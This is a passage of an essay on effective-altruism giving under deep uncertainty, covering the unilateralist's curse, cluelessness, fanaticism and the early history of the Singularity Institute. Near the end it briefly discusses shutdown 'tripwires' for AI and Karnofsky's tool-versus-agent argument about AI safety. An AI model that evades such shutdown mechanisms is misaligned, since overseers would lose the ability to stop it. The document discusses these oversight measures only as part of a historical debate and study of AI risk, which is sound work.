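Bostrom and colleagues propose that anyone who could act alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to remove the bias. Funders can begin by sharing what they know. If they can't talk, or the information is itself dangerous, each can allow for the curse privately by asking what the project is probably worth if everyone else has turned it down, since that is the only case in which her money makes a difference. In one version of their model, each of four funders should act only on an estimate above 1, instead of above 0. A project worth −1 then goes ahead 9 per cent of the time instead of 50, while a project worth +1 still goes ahead 94 per cent of the time.

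Funders can also agree to follow a rule whatever they privately believe ("comply in action, defy in thought"). The table shows how some rules would work for the five foundations.

| Who decides | A project worth −1 goes ahead | A project worth +1 goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one foundation | 58% | almost always |
| One foundation, chosen in advance | 16% | 84% |
| A majority | 3% | 97% |
| All five together | 0.01% | 42% |

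Under the unilateralist's curse, the most optimistic foundation can fund a harmful project alone. Requiring unanimity creates the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic foundation can stop a good project. A majority vote does well at avoiding both errors. Scientists have made a similar collective decision. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. They met at Asilomar in February 1975 and agreed on guidelines. A donor who can't organise a vote can imagine one, and fund the project only if she thinks most of the people who could fund it would approve.

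Choosing the voters is harder. People who thought a project harmful may never have acquired the means to do it, so a vote among those who could do it could leave out its critics. If the project is neglected, those critics may be the only other people who ever considered it. The fact that no one else is working on a project can therefore be evidence that it is dangerous, as well as evidence that it won't work.

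The LessWrong post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* points out that the unilateralist's curse depends on people acting on their first impressions. But if everyone holds back because the others' silence suggests they disapprove, that silence is no longer evidence of what anyone thinks, and each person has a reason to act again. The solution in the post's model is for people with a favourable impression to act only some of the time. If fifteen scientists are each right 75 per cent of the time about whether a paper is safe to publish, each one who favours publishing should do so with a probability of about 15 per cent. They would then publish a harmful paper 43 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent if they all followed their first impressions and 2 per cent if they voted. Consulting the others is therefore much safer than trying to correct for the curse individually.

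### When deference stops good projects

Bostrom and colleagues raise an awkward objection to their own proposal. Much of what people now consider progress began with someone who defied nearly everyone else. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, though most colleagues with access to the papers presumably thought he shouldn't. If he had followed the result of an imaginary vote among those colleagues, he would have kept quiet.

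*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong post, goes further and argues that people already face strong pressure to conform through loyalty, punishment and the loss of jobs or funding. A general rule of deference would therefore add one more obstacle to progress. The post recommends instead debating the specific harm a project might do.

This history is weaker evidence than it looks, because people remember the rebels who turned out to be right, and successes may have been rarer than failures but more spectacular. One reader of the post also noted that the model assumes everyone has the same aim. Many of the officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in what the papers exposed, so their silence was weak evidence about whether releasing the papers would serve the common good. Similarly, a donor should give less weight to an objection from a company whose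 profits the project threatens.

Armstrong (2016) argues in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch such problems. Society also gains when entrepreneurs try ideas that most people think worthless. The curse matters most where nothing catches a mistake: with rare but extreme disasters, in badly regulated fields and with new technologies. Many projects against existential risk involve all three. A donor can safely ignore the majority's doubts about a plan to store food for a global famine, but not about an experiment on a virus.

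### How well-meant projects do damage

According to 80,000 Hours' *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, global health is a relatively safe field for newcomers because it is large and well established, and people can often measure success. Work to prevent extinction is riskier, and AI policy may be the riskiest field the charity recommends. Comparing the project with bed nets therefore has to include the risk of harm, which is probably much greater for the project.

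A project can do harm by drawing attention to a danger. Someone who learns that a new technology could serve as a weapon may want to warn the public so that governments act, but the warning also reaches people who would like such a weapon. This complicates the earlier advice to pay for a cheap test. If the test is meant to find out whether a common virus could be made deadly, a positive result may cause harm even if the donor never funds the rest of the project.

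A project can also speed up a dangerous technology. Some researchers made flu viruses more dangerous to study them. Armstrong notes that such viruses might escape or terrorists might copy the methods. He adds that the researchers tended to defend their work by pointing to the usual internal reviews. Those reviews had developed to deal with ordinary laboratory problems, so passing them gave little reassurance about a rare catastrophe.

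Poor early work can discredit a subject. 80,000 Hours imagines an enthusiast who pitches a half-formed idea to every millionaire likely to be interested. They turn him down and are then less willing to meet anyone with a similar idea. In a new field, a weak paper may also be the first that a talented student reads, and it may put them off the subject.

The case of the physician Ignaz Semmelweis shows how hard it is to draw lessons from such examples. In 1847 he realised that doctors could save patients by washing their hands, and infections on his unit fell sharply. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* lists him among the people who were right to act alone. 80,000 Hours uses him as a warning. He quarrelled with his colleagues, the hospital demoted him, and its doctors stopped washing their hands. Thousands of patients died over the following decades. Both readings can be true, since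 he was right about the infections but his quarrels made it harder for others to act on the discovery.

Finally, a project may take the place of a better one. When 80,000 Hours announced that it would research how people can do the most good with their careers, the announcement led others in its community to delay starting something similar. Suppose a donor funds a team with a 1-in-1,000 chance of success, and a better team, with a 1-in-500 chance, would otherwise start next year. If there is an even chance that the first team deters the second from starting, the donor adds a 1-in-1,000 chance of success and removes half of a 1-in-500 chance, which is also 1 in 1,000. No one else is working on the project when she gives, so premise 3 is true, but her gift doesn't raise the overall chance of success. It would do harm if the first team announced its plans and then never started.

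### AI companies founded for the sake of safety

Concern about dangerous AI motivated some of the founders and early backers of OpenAI (founded in 2015) and Anthropic (founded in 2021). Jaan Tallinn, who had matched donations to the Singularity Institute, led an early investment round in Anthropic. People who share this concern disagree about whether such companies have reduced the danger.

Defenders of safety-focused AI companies think somebody was going to build very capable AI anyway. If so, they argue, it is better to have a careful company among the leaders, where it can test safety methods on the most advanced systems and show its rivals that precautions are affordable. Dalton and Vollmer argue that the first people to talk about developing AI safely influence how everyone else talks about it, so it matters who they are.

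Critics reply that each new company gives its competitors a reason to hurry and attracts money and talented people, some of whom join because of its concern for safety. The curse may apply too, since the people most likely to found such a company are those who most overestimate how much safer it will be than its rivals.

A similar, older case is that of the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that uranium might make an immensely powerful bomb and at first decided to tell no one. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on one, so he confided in colleagues. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this set off Britain's bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project. But he had been right that other scientists were making the same discovery, so staying silent might only have delayed the bomb.

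The two sides disagree about whether a careful new company would reduce the risk of catastrophe by more than the added competition would increase it. As a rough example, suppose the risk is 10 per cent if an existing company builds the technology first and 6 per cent if the newcomer does, and the newcomer has a 1-in-4 chance of getting there first. Founding it then lowers the risk by 1 percentage point on average (0.25 × 4). But if the extra competition makes every company cut corners, and this adds more than 1 point whoever wins, founding the company increases the risk overall. Nobody can measure this effect directly for OpenAI or Anthropic, because we can't observe what would have happened without them. Their success in building advanced systems is consistent with their having either lowered the risk or raised it.

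### Not knowing even the direction

Someone could foresee all these harms, at least in outline. Some philosophers worry that unforeseeable effects matter more than foreseeable ones, so that no one can tell whether an action's expected value is positive or negative. They call this cluelessness.

Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, considers someone who helps an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which changes which children they conceive, and those children's lives affect others for thousands of years. Such effects don't cancel out exactly. If a million of them are each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of good, the total will on average be about 800 units from zero. But nobody has any reason to think these effects favour helping over walking past, so they don't change the expected value of either.

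Greaves uses the term "complex cluelessness" for cases where there are real arguments on both sides about whether an action does more good than harm. Saving children with mosquito nets affects the size of the population, perhaps by changing how many children people have later, and people disagree about whether a larger population would be good. Foreign charity may also weaken the pressure on governments to provide decent health care. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so a donor can't assume they cancel out. A donor who finds the project too uncertain therefore can't avoid uncertainty by buying nets instead.

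One response is to use a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. Suppose the donor accepts the 1-in-1,000 chance of success but thinks the chance of an equal harm could be from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500. The project's expected effect then ranges from 7,380 lives saved to 8,200 lost. Under the maximality rule, she should prefer one option only if it does better on every probability in the range. Nets, at 200 lives saved, fall in between, so she may choose either. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) finds the rule plausible and applies it to nets as well. He concludes that someone who wants only to do the most good need not prefer nets to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends an average of about $7,500 on a treat for a critically ill child.

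Many people would rather reject the method than accept that conclusion. A commenter in the discussion *Andreas Mogensen’s “Maximal Cluelessness”* argued that probabilities should be precise, and that similar reasoning would leave him clueless about his own interests, yet he had no intention of wandering blindly into the road. On this view, the donor should act on her best guess. But if she guesses a 1-in-1,500 chance of harm, the project saves about 2,700 lives in expectation, and if she guesses 1 in 900, it loses about 900. *Should you go with your best guess*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects the demand for a precise figure when the evidence doesn't support one. The donor has almost no evidence about a project that nobody has tried, far less than the commenter has about traffic.

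The earlier reply was that people who work against extinction need only keep humanity alive. This assumes that the future will be good on the whole. *Axiological Cluelessness*, a preprint, finds that if people are deeply ignorant about whether the future will be good, reducing existential risk can be less cost-effective than funding some global health charities. A donor who counts only people alive now avoids this doubt, because extinction would kill them however good or bad the distant future would have been.

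*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) develops rules for setting aside the consequences one is clueless about and deciding based on the rest. In the worked example, this would let the donor ignore the next million years and still count the 8.2 billion people who could die in her lifetime. But if she can't tell whether the project would make their deaths more or less likely, she has to set those lives aside too, and choose between the project and the nets based only on the children the nets would protect from malaria.

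## Whether to maximise expected value when the chance is tiny

Suppose the donor resolves these doubts, settling on a chance of success and a smaller chance of harm, and the project still has a higher expected value than mosquito nets. She should then fund it, according to premise 5, because she should choose the option with the higher expected value. In the worked example, that means giving up the certainty of saving 200 lives for a one-in-a-million chance of preventing an extinction. Many people who accept expected value for ordinary gambles think it gives the wrong answer when the chance is this low, or at least when it is as low as one in a trillion.

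### The devil's chain of bets

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine that you are on your deathbed and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ten-year ticket that works with probability 0.999. You accept. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and each further swap again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

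| Swaps | Chance that the ticket works | Happy years if it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | certain | 1 |
| 693 | 1 in 2 | 10⁶⁹³ |
| 6,905 | 1 in 1,000 | 10⁶⁹⁰⁵ |
| 13,809 | 1 in a million | 10¹³⁸⁰⁹ |
| 50,000 | 2 in 10²² | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ |

After 50,000 swaps, you die that night. Each swap looked like a bargain, but together they cost you a year of life for practically nothing. Beckstead and Thomas show that there are only three ways to respond:

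- You can be reckless and accept every swap. You then hold that any certain good, however large, is worse than some tiny chance of a large enough finite good. Other philosophers call this fanaticism.
- You can be timid and refuse a swap somewhere along the chain. You then hold that a slight fall in the chance can sometimes outweigh any increase in the prize.
- You can say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first. Your preferences are then not transitive.

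A donor can fund the project in the worked example without being a fanatic. Fanaticism is only the view that for any chance, however small, some prize would be large enough to justify taking it, and the prize in the example is fixed at 8.2 billion lives. The dispute over fanaticism matters more to people who accept far lower chances because they count 10¹⁶ or 10⁵² future lives.

Correcting for errors in the estimate doesn't settle the dispute either, because the correction is always finite and a large enough prize can outweigh it. In one of Russell's models, someone who estimates the chance that a mugger is honest at one in a trillion should divide that probability by 225. They can then turn down an offer whose expected return seemed to be a hundred times its cost, but should still accept one whose expected return seemed to be a thousand times its cost.

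### What each answer costs

It seems hard to deny that one option is better than another if it is better than every possible result of the other. Fanaticism conflicts with this principle. In the St Petersburg game, you have a 1-in-2 chance of winning 2 units of value, a 1-in-4 chance of 4, a 1-in-8 chance of 8, and so on. Each possibility adds one unit to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite, though every actual win is finite. Suppose you can play either of two such games. Whatever you win in the first, you would rather exchange it for a chance to play the second. Yet before you play, neither game is better than the other. Beckstead and Thomas construct a similar game that creates the same conflict for every fanatic, including those who don't calculate expected values.

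Fanatics also struggle to reject Pascal's wager. If a tiny chance of enough happy years beats any certain reward, a tiny chance of infinitely many must beat it too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who could build a utopia and are nearly sure that nobody can create infinite value. If they were fanatics, they would probably spend almost everything on research into infinite value instead, and stop only once they were completely certain it was hopeless. Pursuing infinite value may change less about what we should do today, because whatever helps humanity survive probably also improves its chance of finding infinite value. But fanatics would still have odd reasons for their choices. For example, their main reason not to smoke would be that they might live until somebody discovered how to give them an infinite reward.

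Timidity also has implausible consequences. Suppose a raffle gives you a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people. Someone raises the prize to 10,000 people, except that one win in a hundred saves only 999. This surely makes the raffle better. A second change raises the usual prize to 100,000 and lowers the rare one to 998. After a thousand such changes, you have a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people, and the rare win saves nobody. A timid person has to say either that at least one change was no improvement, or that the final raffle is no better than the first even though every change improved it.

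Timidity can also make a choice depend on events that nobody can affect. Suppose *n* people might exist in another galaxy, whatever you do. You can add either a minute chance that another *n* people exist here, or a trillion times that chance that a trillion times as many people exist here. The second option looks far better, but Beckstead and Thomas show that in some cases like this a timid person has to deny that it is, because of the people who might exist in the other galaxy.

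Giving up transitivity avoids both sets of problems but makes it hard to choose at all. A donor who prefers the project to a school, the school to nets and nets to the project could pay a small fee for each switch and end up with her original option, having lost the fees. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to give up transitivity, though they think their arguments could reasonably make someone more confident in that option.

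The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel draws a different lesson in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024). He treats decision theory as a tool that people have mostly done without, and thinks they can put it aside when huge values lead to paradox. A donor could reasonably do that with the devil's tickets. It is less clear that she can do it with the worked example, since 8.2 billion lives is a large number but doesn't lead to paradox, and she still has to decide where to send the money.

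A funder might hope to avoid fanaticism by giving it only a small chance of being true. Beckstead and Thomas argue that this fails if she applies expected utility to moral theories as well as to events. Her overall scale of value is then a weighted sum of the theories' scales. If even one theory's scale has no upper limit, neither does the sum, so she has to act as fanaticism recommends. They think this is as much a reason to doubt the method as to accept the conclusion. She could instead follow whichever theory she finds most likely.

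### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, accepts the fanatical conclusion in a case much like the donor's. You have $2,000, which can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research into computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter that will be common in the far future. Funding the research has a tiny chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson argues that this option is better even if the chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, although he shares the intuition that this is absurd.

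He distrusts that intuition because people handle low probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1-in-a-million chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss. These mistakes weaken an appeal to gut feeling, but they don't show which way it errs at 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, where nobody has experience.

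Wilkinson's simplest argument has two premises:

1. If A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
2. There is some fixed proportion by which you can always cut the chance of a prize and make up for it by enlarging the prize enough. For example, a 0.0001 per cent cut might always be worth accepting for a vastly larger rescue.

If you apply the second premise often enough, the chance falls below any level you like, and by the first premise the last gamble is better than the certainty you began with. The strongest reply is to deny the second premise, since there may be a point, perhaps a vague one, beyond which no prize can compensate for a lower chance. Wilkinson admits that denying it may seem a minor concession, so he offers further arguments that don't depend on that premise.

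One argument for fanaticism is that anyone who rejects it must either be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability or rank the same pair of gambles differently when all the stakes grow in proportion. For example, she might prefer a 1-in-1,000 chance of saving a million people to saving 200 for certain, but reverse her preference when both numbers of lives are a trillion times larger. Someone who thinks additional lives eventually add less value will expect that reversal, so this argument is unlikely to persuade her.

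His other arguments adapt an old objection by Derek Parfit, who thought it absurd that the value of having a child today could depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. If the amount of good already in the world affects how much more good counts, the choice between the project and nets could depend on Egyptian history, and a donor should research that history before she gives. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson defends this argument against objections by Russell and the philosopher Zachary Goodsell.

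The last argument concerns a donor who denies fanaticism. She may know that she would choose nets whatever she learned about the distant past, yet be unable to justify choosing them before she learns about it. That looks irrational. But fanatics have the same problem with the two St Petersburg games. They know that they would prefer the second whatever they learned about the first, yet they can't prefer it now. So the argument doesn't clearly favour either side.

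### Ignoring chances below a cut-off

The most direct way to avoid fanaticism is to treat sufficiently low chances as zero. As we saw, Buffon's cut-off rules out the worked example, but Monton's far lower one does not.

According to Wilkinson, Monton argues for a cut-off on the grounds that you only live once. Someone who made the same fanatical bet often enough would eventually win, but nobody lives long enough to make it that often. Wilkinson replies that this matters less in ethics, because how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, and some of their bets can succeed even if most fail. But donors who all fund the same project are making a single bet, so they can't count on some of them winning when others lose.

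The philosopher Nicholas Smith offers another argument for ignoring tiny chances. Nobody can measure a probability exactly, so any rule has to allow a margin of error. Since we may ignore outcomes with a chance of zero, we may also ignore those with a chance below some small margin. Wilkinson objects that the new rule needs a margin too. If we may ignore chances below one in a trillion, we may also ignore those below two in a trillion, then three, and so on until we may ignore everything.

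A cut-off also requires a way to count outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas point out that "ten years of happy life" covers countless slightly different lives, each of which may have a chance below the cut-off. They repair the rule by ignoring only the extreme ends of the range of outcomes, except to break ties. But then a chance of saving one person that is just above the cut-off is better than a chance of saving 10⁸⁰ people that is just below it. Kosonen's asteroid operators would also not fire under either version of the rule.

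Whether a cut-off rules out the project also depends on which probabilities it applies to. The project raises humanity's chance of survival from 95 per cent to 95.0001 per cent, and neither figure is near a cut-off. A donor who applies the cut-off to the chance that humanity survives, rather than to the chance that her gift makes the difference, therefore has no tiny probability to ignore. She can follow even Buffon's rule and still fund the project.

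### Putting a ceiling on value

Maximising expected value leads to fanaticism only if there is no limit to how good an outcome can be. Suppose no rescue can count for more than a billion times as much as saving one life. The project in the worked example is then worth 1,000 expected lives (a billion divided by a million), five times as many as the nets save. The nets would do better only if the limit were below 200 million lives, but then killing everyone would be no worse than killing 200 million people, which is hard to believe. A plausible limit therefore rules out projects that rely on 10⁵² future lives, but not the one in the worked example.

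A ceiling on value has strange effects even when the odds are ordinary. Beckstead and Thomas compare two bets on a fair coin. If it lands heads, the first gives you 10¹⁰ years of happy life and the second gives you 10⁸⁰. If it lands tails, you suffer for an hour under the first and for an hour and one second under the second. If 10¹⁰ years is already close enough to the ceiling, the additional happy years add less value than the extra second of suffering takes away, so the first bet is better.

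A ceiling on value can even encourage long shots. In an imagined utopia, historians are almost certain that the past was wonderful too, but there is a far-fetched conspiracy theory that it was terrible. If the historians are right, the world is already about as good as it can be, so a benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing. It may therefore be better to help a few people if the conspiracy theory is true than to help everyone if the historians are right, because help still adds much value only if the past was terrible.

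### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

Most people would say you may choose 30 units of something good for certain over an even chance of 100, although the gamble is worth 50 on average. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, uses this example to argue that it is permissible to be averse to risk. In the best-known theory of this kind, by the philosopher Lara Buchak, a chance *p* of a prize with value *u*, and nothing otherwise, is worth r(p) × u, where *r* describes your attitude to risk. If r(p) = p², an even chance counts as a quarter, so the gamble is worth 25 and you should take the 30.

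A donor can apply this rule to the worked example in two ways:

- She may be averse to risk about how many people her gift saves. A one-in-a-million chance then counts as one in a trillion, and the project is worth 0.008 of a life. She should buy nets.
- She may be averse to risk about how the world turns out. The project then adds 0.950001² − 0.95², or 0.0000019, which is worth about 15,600 lives. She should fund the project even more eagerly than someone who goes by expected value, because extinction is the bad outcome that she wants to avoid.

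Neither version prevents fanaticism. If value has no upper limit, someone can always make up for the lower weight by offering a larger prize.

Once the donor counts future generations, extinction may no longer be the worst outcome. Pettigrew imagines a choice between a Happy Future Fund, which lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and a Quiet End Foundation, which raises the chance of a painless extinction by the same amount. He gives a 1-in-100,000 chance to a billion years of bliss and a 1-in-10-million chance to a billion years of equally intense misery. Preventing extinction raises both chances in proportion. The Happy Future Fund clearly has the higher expected value, because bliss is a hundred times more likely than misery.

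Under r(p) = p², bliss gets a weight of 1 in 10 billion. Misery gets about 2 in 10 million, because the rule gives extra weight to the worst outcome. Misery now counts 2,000 times as much as bliss, and the Quiet End Foundation ranks highest.

Pettigrew doesn't say whether we should accept this conclusion or give up one of the assumptions behind it. The result depends on his guess about how likely a miserable future is. If the chance were only 1 in a billion, the same calculation would favour the Happy Future Fund. Still, few people would end the world to avoid a 1-in-10-million danger when a wonderful future was much more likely. A rule that implies we should do so seems at least as hard to accept as fanaticism.

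### Stochastic dominance

*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2019) starts from a more modest rule that forbids only choosing a stochastically dominated option. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. Taken alone, neither the project nor the nets dominates the other, because the nets give a better chance of saving at least 200 people and the project gives a better chance of saving at least a billion.

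Tarsney adds that a donor who cares about the total value in the world has no idea how much there is already. This changes the comparison. Suppose her uncertainty spreads so widely that each possible total, counted in lives, has roughly a one-in-a-trillion chance. Now pick any level of value that the world might or might not reach:

1. The nets add 200 lives. They make the difference only if the world would otherwise fall short by less than 200, which has a chance of 200 in a trillion.
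2. The project, if it works, adds 8.2 billion lives, so it makes the difference if the world would fall short by less than that. The chance of such a shortfall is 8.2 billion in a trillion. Multiplied by the one-in-a-million chance that the project works, this comes to 8,200 in a trillion.
3. The project is therefore 41 times as likely as the nets to make the difference, and if this holds at every level, the project dominates.

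This is the same factor of 41 as under expected value, but Tarsney's rule doesn't require anyone to maximise expected value, and it treats very low chances differently. The project can't raise the chance of reaching any level of value by more than its own chance of working, however valuable success would be. If that chance is 1 in 10¹⁸, the nets raise the chance of reaching some levels by more than the project does, so the donor may choose either option.

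The rule requires her to take reasonable gambles and leaves extreme ones optional, which matches many people's intuitions. But where the line falls between the two depends on her uncertainty. If the possible totals were spread over 10³⁰ lives instead of a trillion, she could be required to act even on a 1-in-10¹⁸ chance. Tarsney defends this dependence, though he grants that it seems implausible at first. Someone who found it absurd for her choice to depend on archaeology may also object to its depending on astronomy.

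### Wanting to make a difference

A donor who funds the project will almost certainly achieve nothing, and she may care more about that than about how the world turns out. She would then judge each option by the difference it makes and prefer a difference she is likely to make. This is the first way of applying Buchak's rule above, and it favours the nets.

Someone with this preference may do less for the people she wants to help. Suppose a rescue ship is waiting at the northern of two reefs. A ferry with ten passengers will hit one of them, with equal probability, and the ship can save only people at its own reef. If the ship moves south, it can also save a swimmer stranded there. Moving gives an even chance of saving eleven people or one, which is plainly better than the even chance of saving ten or none by staying. But if the ferry hits the northern reef, moving the ship will result in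 nine more deaths than staying. Someone cautious enough about her own effect will therefore leave the ship where it is, so the swimmer will drown.

In a 2022 manuscript, Hilary Greaves, Teruji Thomas, Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill criticised the desire to make a difference. Beckstead and Thomas think that the manuscript's objections apply to every timid view. A donor may still understandably want her gift to achieve something, much as she may want to meet the people it helps. But that is a reason about her own life, and it doesn't show that nets do more good.

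### When opposite possibilities cancel

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, accept maximising expected value but deny that it requires anyone to pay the mugger, who promises a fantastic reward in return for your wallet. Some other stranger might give you the same reward because you refused, and you have no reason to think this any less likely, so the two possibilities cancel. The mugger's trick is to make you think about only one of them. His request is also some evidence against his promise, since a being with unlimited powers would be unlikely to need your wallet.

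This reply doesn't apply to every small chance. Each car journey has only a slight chance of making climate change worse, but it has an even smaller chance of making it better, so the two don't cancel. Hiller and Hasan say the same test applies to risks to people in the distant future, and think at least some of those risks do cancel.

In the worked example, the project has a plan that outsiders can inspect. If the plan gives them reason to think that success is more likely than an equal harm, the two don't cancel out, and the donor should go by expected value. If the chance of success were 1 in 10¹⁵, it is hard to imagine evidence that could show the harm was less likely. The reply therefore works best against projects with the smallest chances of success, and it doesn't require anyone to choose a cut-off.

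### Looking for better odds

Yudkowsky replies that several technologies could decide humanity's future, including artificial intelligence, advanced biotechnology and machines built atom by atom. He thinks this gives people so many ways to affect the future that someone considering a tiny chance of saving the world should be able to find a much better one. In his view, nobody who looks around should have to compare nets with a tiny chance, and he doesn't claim that nets are better.

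If he is right, the donor can leave the dispute about premise 5 to philosophers. The reply usually helps even if the project is the only one that addresses its particular danger, because a donor can move her money to a different danger. An astronomer who knows only about comets may have nothing better to work on, but someone with $100 can give it to a team that monitors epidemics.

The exception is when one danger is so likely to kill everyone that reducing the others barely improves humanity's chance of survival. Suppose a comet has a 99 per cent chance of killing everyone, and all other dangers together have a 5 per cent chance. A project certain to lower the risk from the other dangers by one percentage point would raise the chance of survival by only 0.01 percentage points, because the comet will probably kill everyone anyway. A project with a 1-in-1,000 chance of stopping the comet would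 raise it by about 0.09 percentage points, nine times as much. But if the comet had only a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, the reliable project would raise the chance of survival by 200 times as much as the unlikely one.

The reply also fails once the better projects have all the money they can use. A donor who arrives then has to choose between the unlikely project and something like nets, so she has to decide whether to accept premise 5.

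### How the rules judge the worked example

The table varies the project's chance of success and keeps the rest of the worked example the same. The project's chance of preventing an extinction is a thousandth of the figure at the top of each column. Each cell shows how many lives must be at stake before the donor should choose the project over nets: the 8.2 billion people alive now, Bostrom's low figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, or his high figure of 10⁵². "Never" means that none of the three is enough. The cut-offs apply to the chance of preventing an extinction, and both rows on risk aversion use r(p) = p².

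| Rule | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | people alive now | 10¹⁶ | 10⁵² |
| Buffon's cut-off | never | never | never |
| Monton's cut-off | people alive now | 10¹⁶ | never |
| Ceiling of a billion lives | people alive now | never | never |
| Risk aversion about the difference she makes | 10¹⁶ | 10⁵² | 10⁵² |
| Risk aversion about how the world turns out, with Pettigrew's figures for the long future | people alive now | never | never |
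| Stochastic dominance, with uncertainty spread over a trillion lives | people alive now | 10¹⁶ | never required |
| Expected value after opposite possibilities cancel | people alive now | 10¹⁶, if success is likelier than harm | probably never |
| Yudkowsky's limit of 1 in 2,000, if better odds are available | never | never | never |

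## How earlier projects of this kind turned out

Every row of that table assumes a chance of success for the project. A donor might try to estimate that chance from how earlier projects that few people would fund turned out. The Singularity Institute is the natural one to start with, because most of the argument's premises first appeared in appeals on its behalf, and donors have had 25 years to see its results.

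### The institute's first twelve years

Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, when almost nobody was working on the dangers of highly intelligent machines. The founders weren't either. According to MIRI (2024), the institute's name since 2013, they wanted to build AI more intelligent than people as quickly as possible, because they assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky then decided this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to the problem of making such an AI safe, which researchers now call alignment.

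Someone who gave to the institute in 2001 because nobody else was doing its work would have been right about that, but her money would have gone towards something the institute now thinks would probably kill everyone.

The institute stayed small for a decade, with a budget of $541,080 in 2009. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly tried to build communities of people who cared about existential risk and clear reasoning. In June 2010 Karnofsky wrote on GiveWell's blog that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed at them, but he didn't think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors. The next year he questioned Jaan Tallinn, one of its main backers, and they discussed "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it behaved unexpectedly (Tallinn and Karnofsky 2011). Tallinn admitted that such tools were hard to value when nobody knew how soon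 they would be needed, and Karnofsky answered that this was exactly his problem with the work.

### Karnofsky's critique

By May 2012, Karnofsky thought the institute's work would most likely have no effect on the risk of catastrophe, but was more likely to raise it than to lower it. He gave three main reasons.

He first imagined that the institute had built an AI, written a proof that it was safe, and had a hundred of the world's best-qualified people check the proof. He put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent if the institute then switched the AI on. Cryptographers often find that a system they had proved secure is insecure, because the proof contains a mistake or defines security wrongly. They can repair the system and try again, but the institute would have had only one attempt.

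Karnofsky's second reason was that the institute ignored a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, finds and displays the best route, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would choose the best action and then carry it out. He thought that advanced AI would probably begin as a tool, and that people could use it to study safety before anyone built an agent. In his view, the institute was encouraging the more dangerous design by concentrating on how to build a safe agent.

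Third, he thought it over 90 per cent likely that the institute's distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would prove meaningless or unimportant for the AI that people eventually built.

If he was right, the size of the stakes couldn't justify the institute, because larger stakes would only increase the expected harm.

He also doubted the organisation. It had few impressive endorsements, published little for the size of its staff, and avoided tests that might have shown whether it was any good. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, or 22 per cent of that year's budget.

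Karnofsky rejected the idea that donors should support an organisation because it is the only one working on their cause. He suggested that they put their money into a fund reserved for existential risk and wait for something better. A visible pool of unspent money might encourage someone to start a better organisation, or encourage the institute to improve. Premise 4 has a gap here, because a donor who could pay someone now could instead save the money for whoever comes along later.

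The institute's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft and agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially those about past competence, or ones the institute had not answered clearly in writing. But he thought reforming the institute would be easier than replacing it, because it already had donors, staff and experience. He responded to the point about tools by saying that people have strong incentives to build agents, so even if the first six teams built only tools, the seventh could build an agent and destroy the world.

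The first widely used chatbots mostly answered questions, as Karnofsky would have expected. Their makers soon turned them into agents that write and run programs or use websites, as Muehlhauser would have expected. Neither prediction shows whether the institute's work in 2012 was worth funding.

### A change of mind and $14.6 million

In January 2014, Karnofsky said in *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* that he was interested in global catastrophic risks, which include disasters that fall short of extinction. Karnofsky (2016) explained why he had come to take the danger from AI much more seriously. He had guessed that experts had good reasons to be unconcerned and weren't bothering to explain them. After talking to many of them, he found that most had never examined the question, and he concluded that no established field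 had the relevant expertise.

Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker he then led, went on to support the institute four times:

| Date | Grant |
|---|---|
| August 2016 | $500,000 |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 over three years |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 over two years |
| April 2020 | $7,703,750 |

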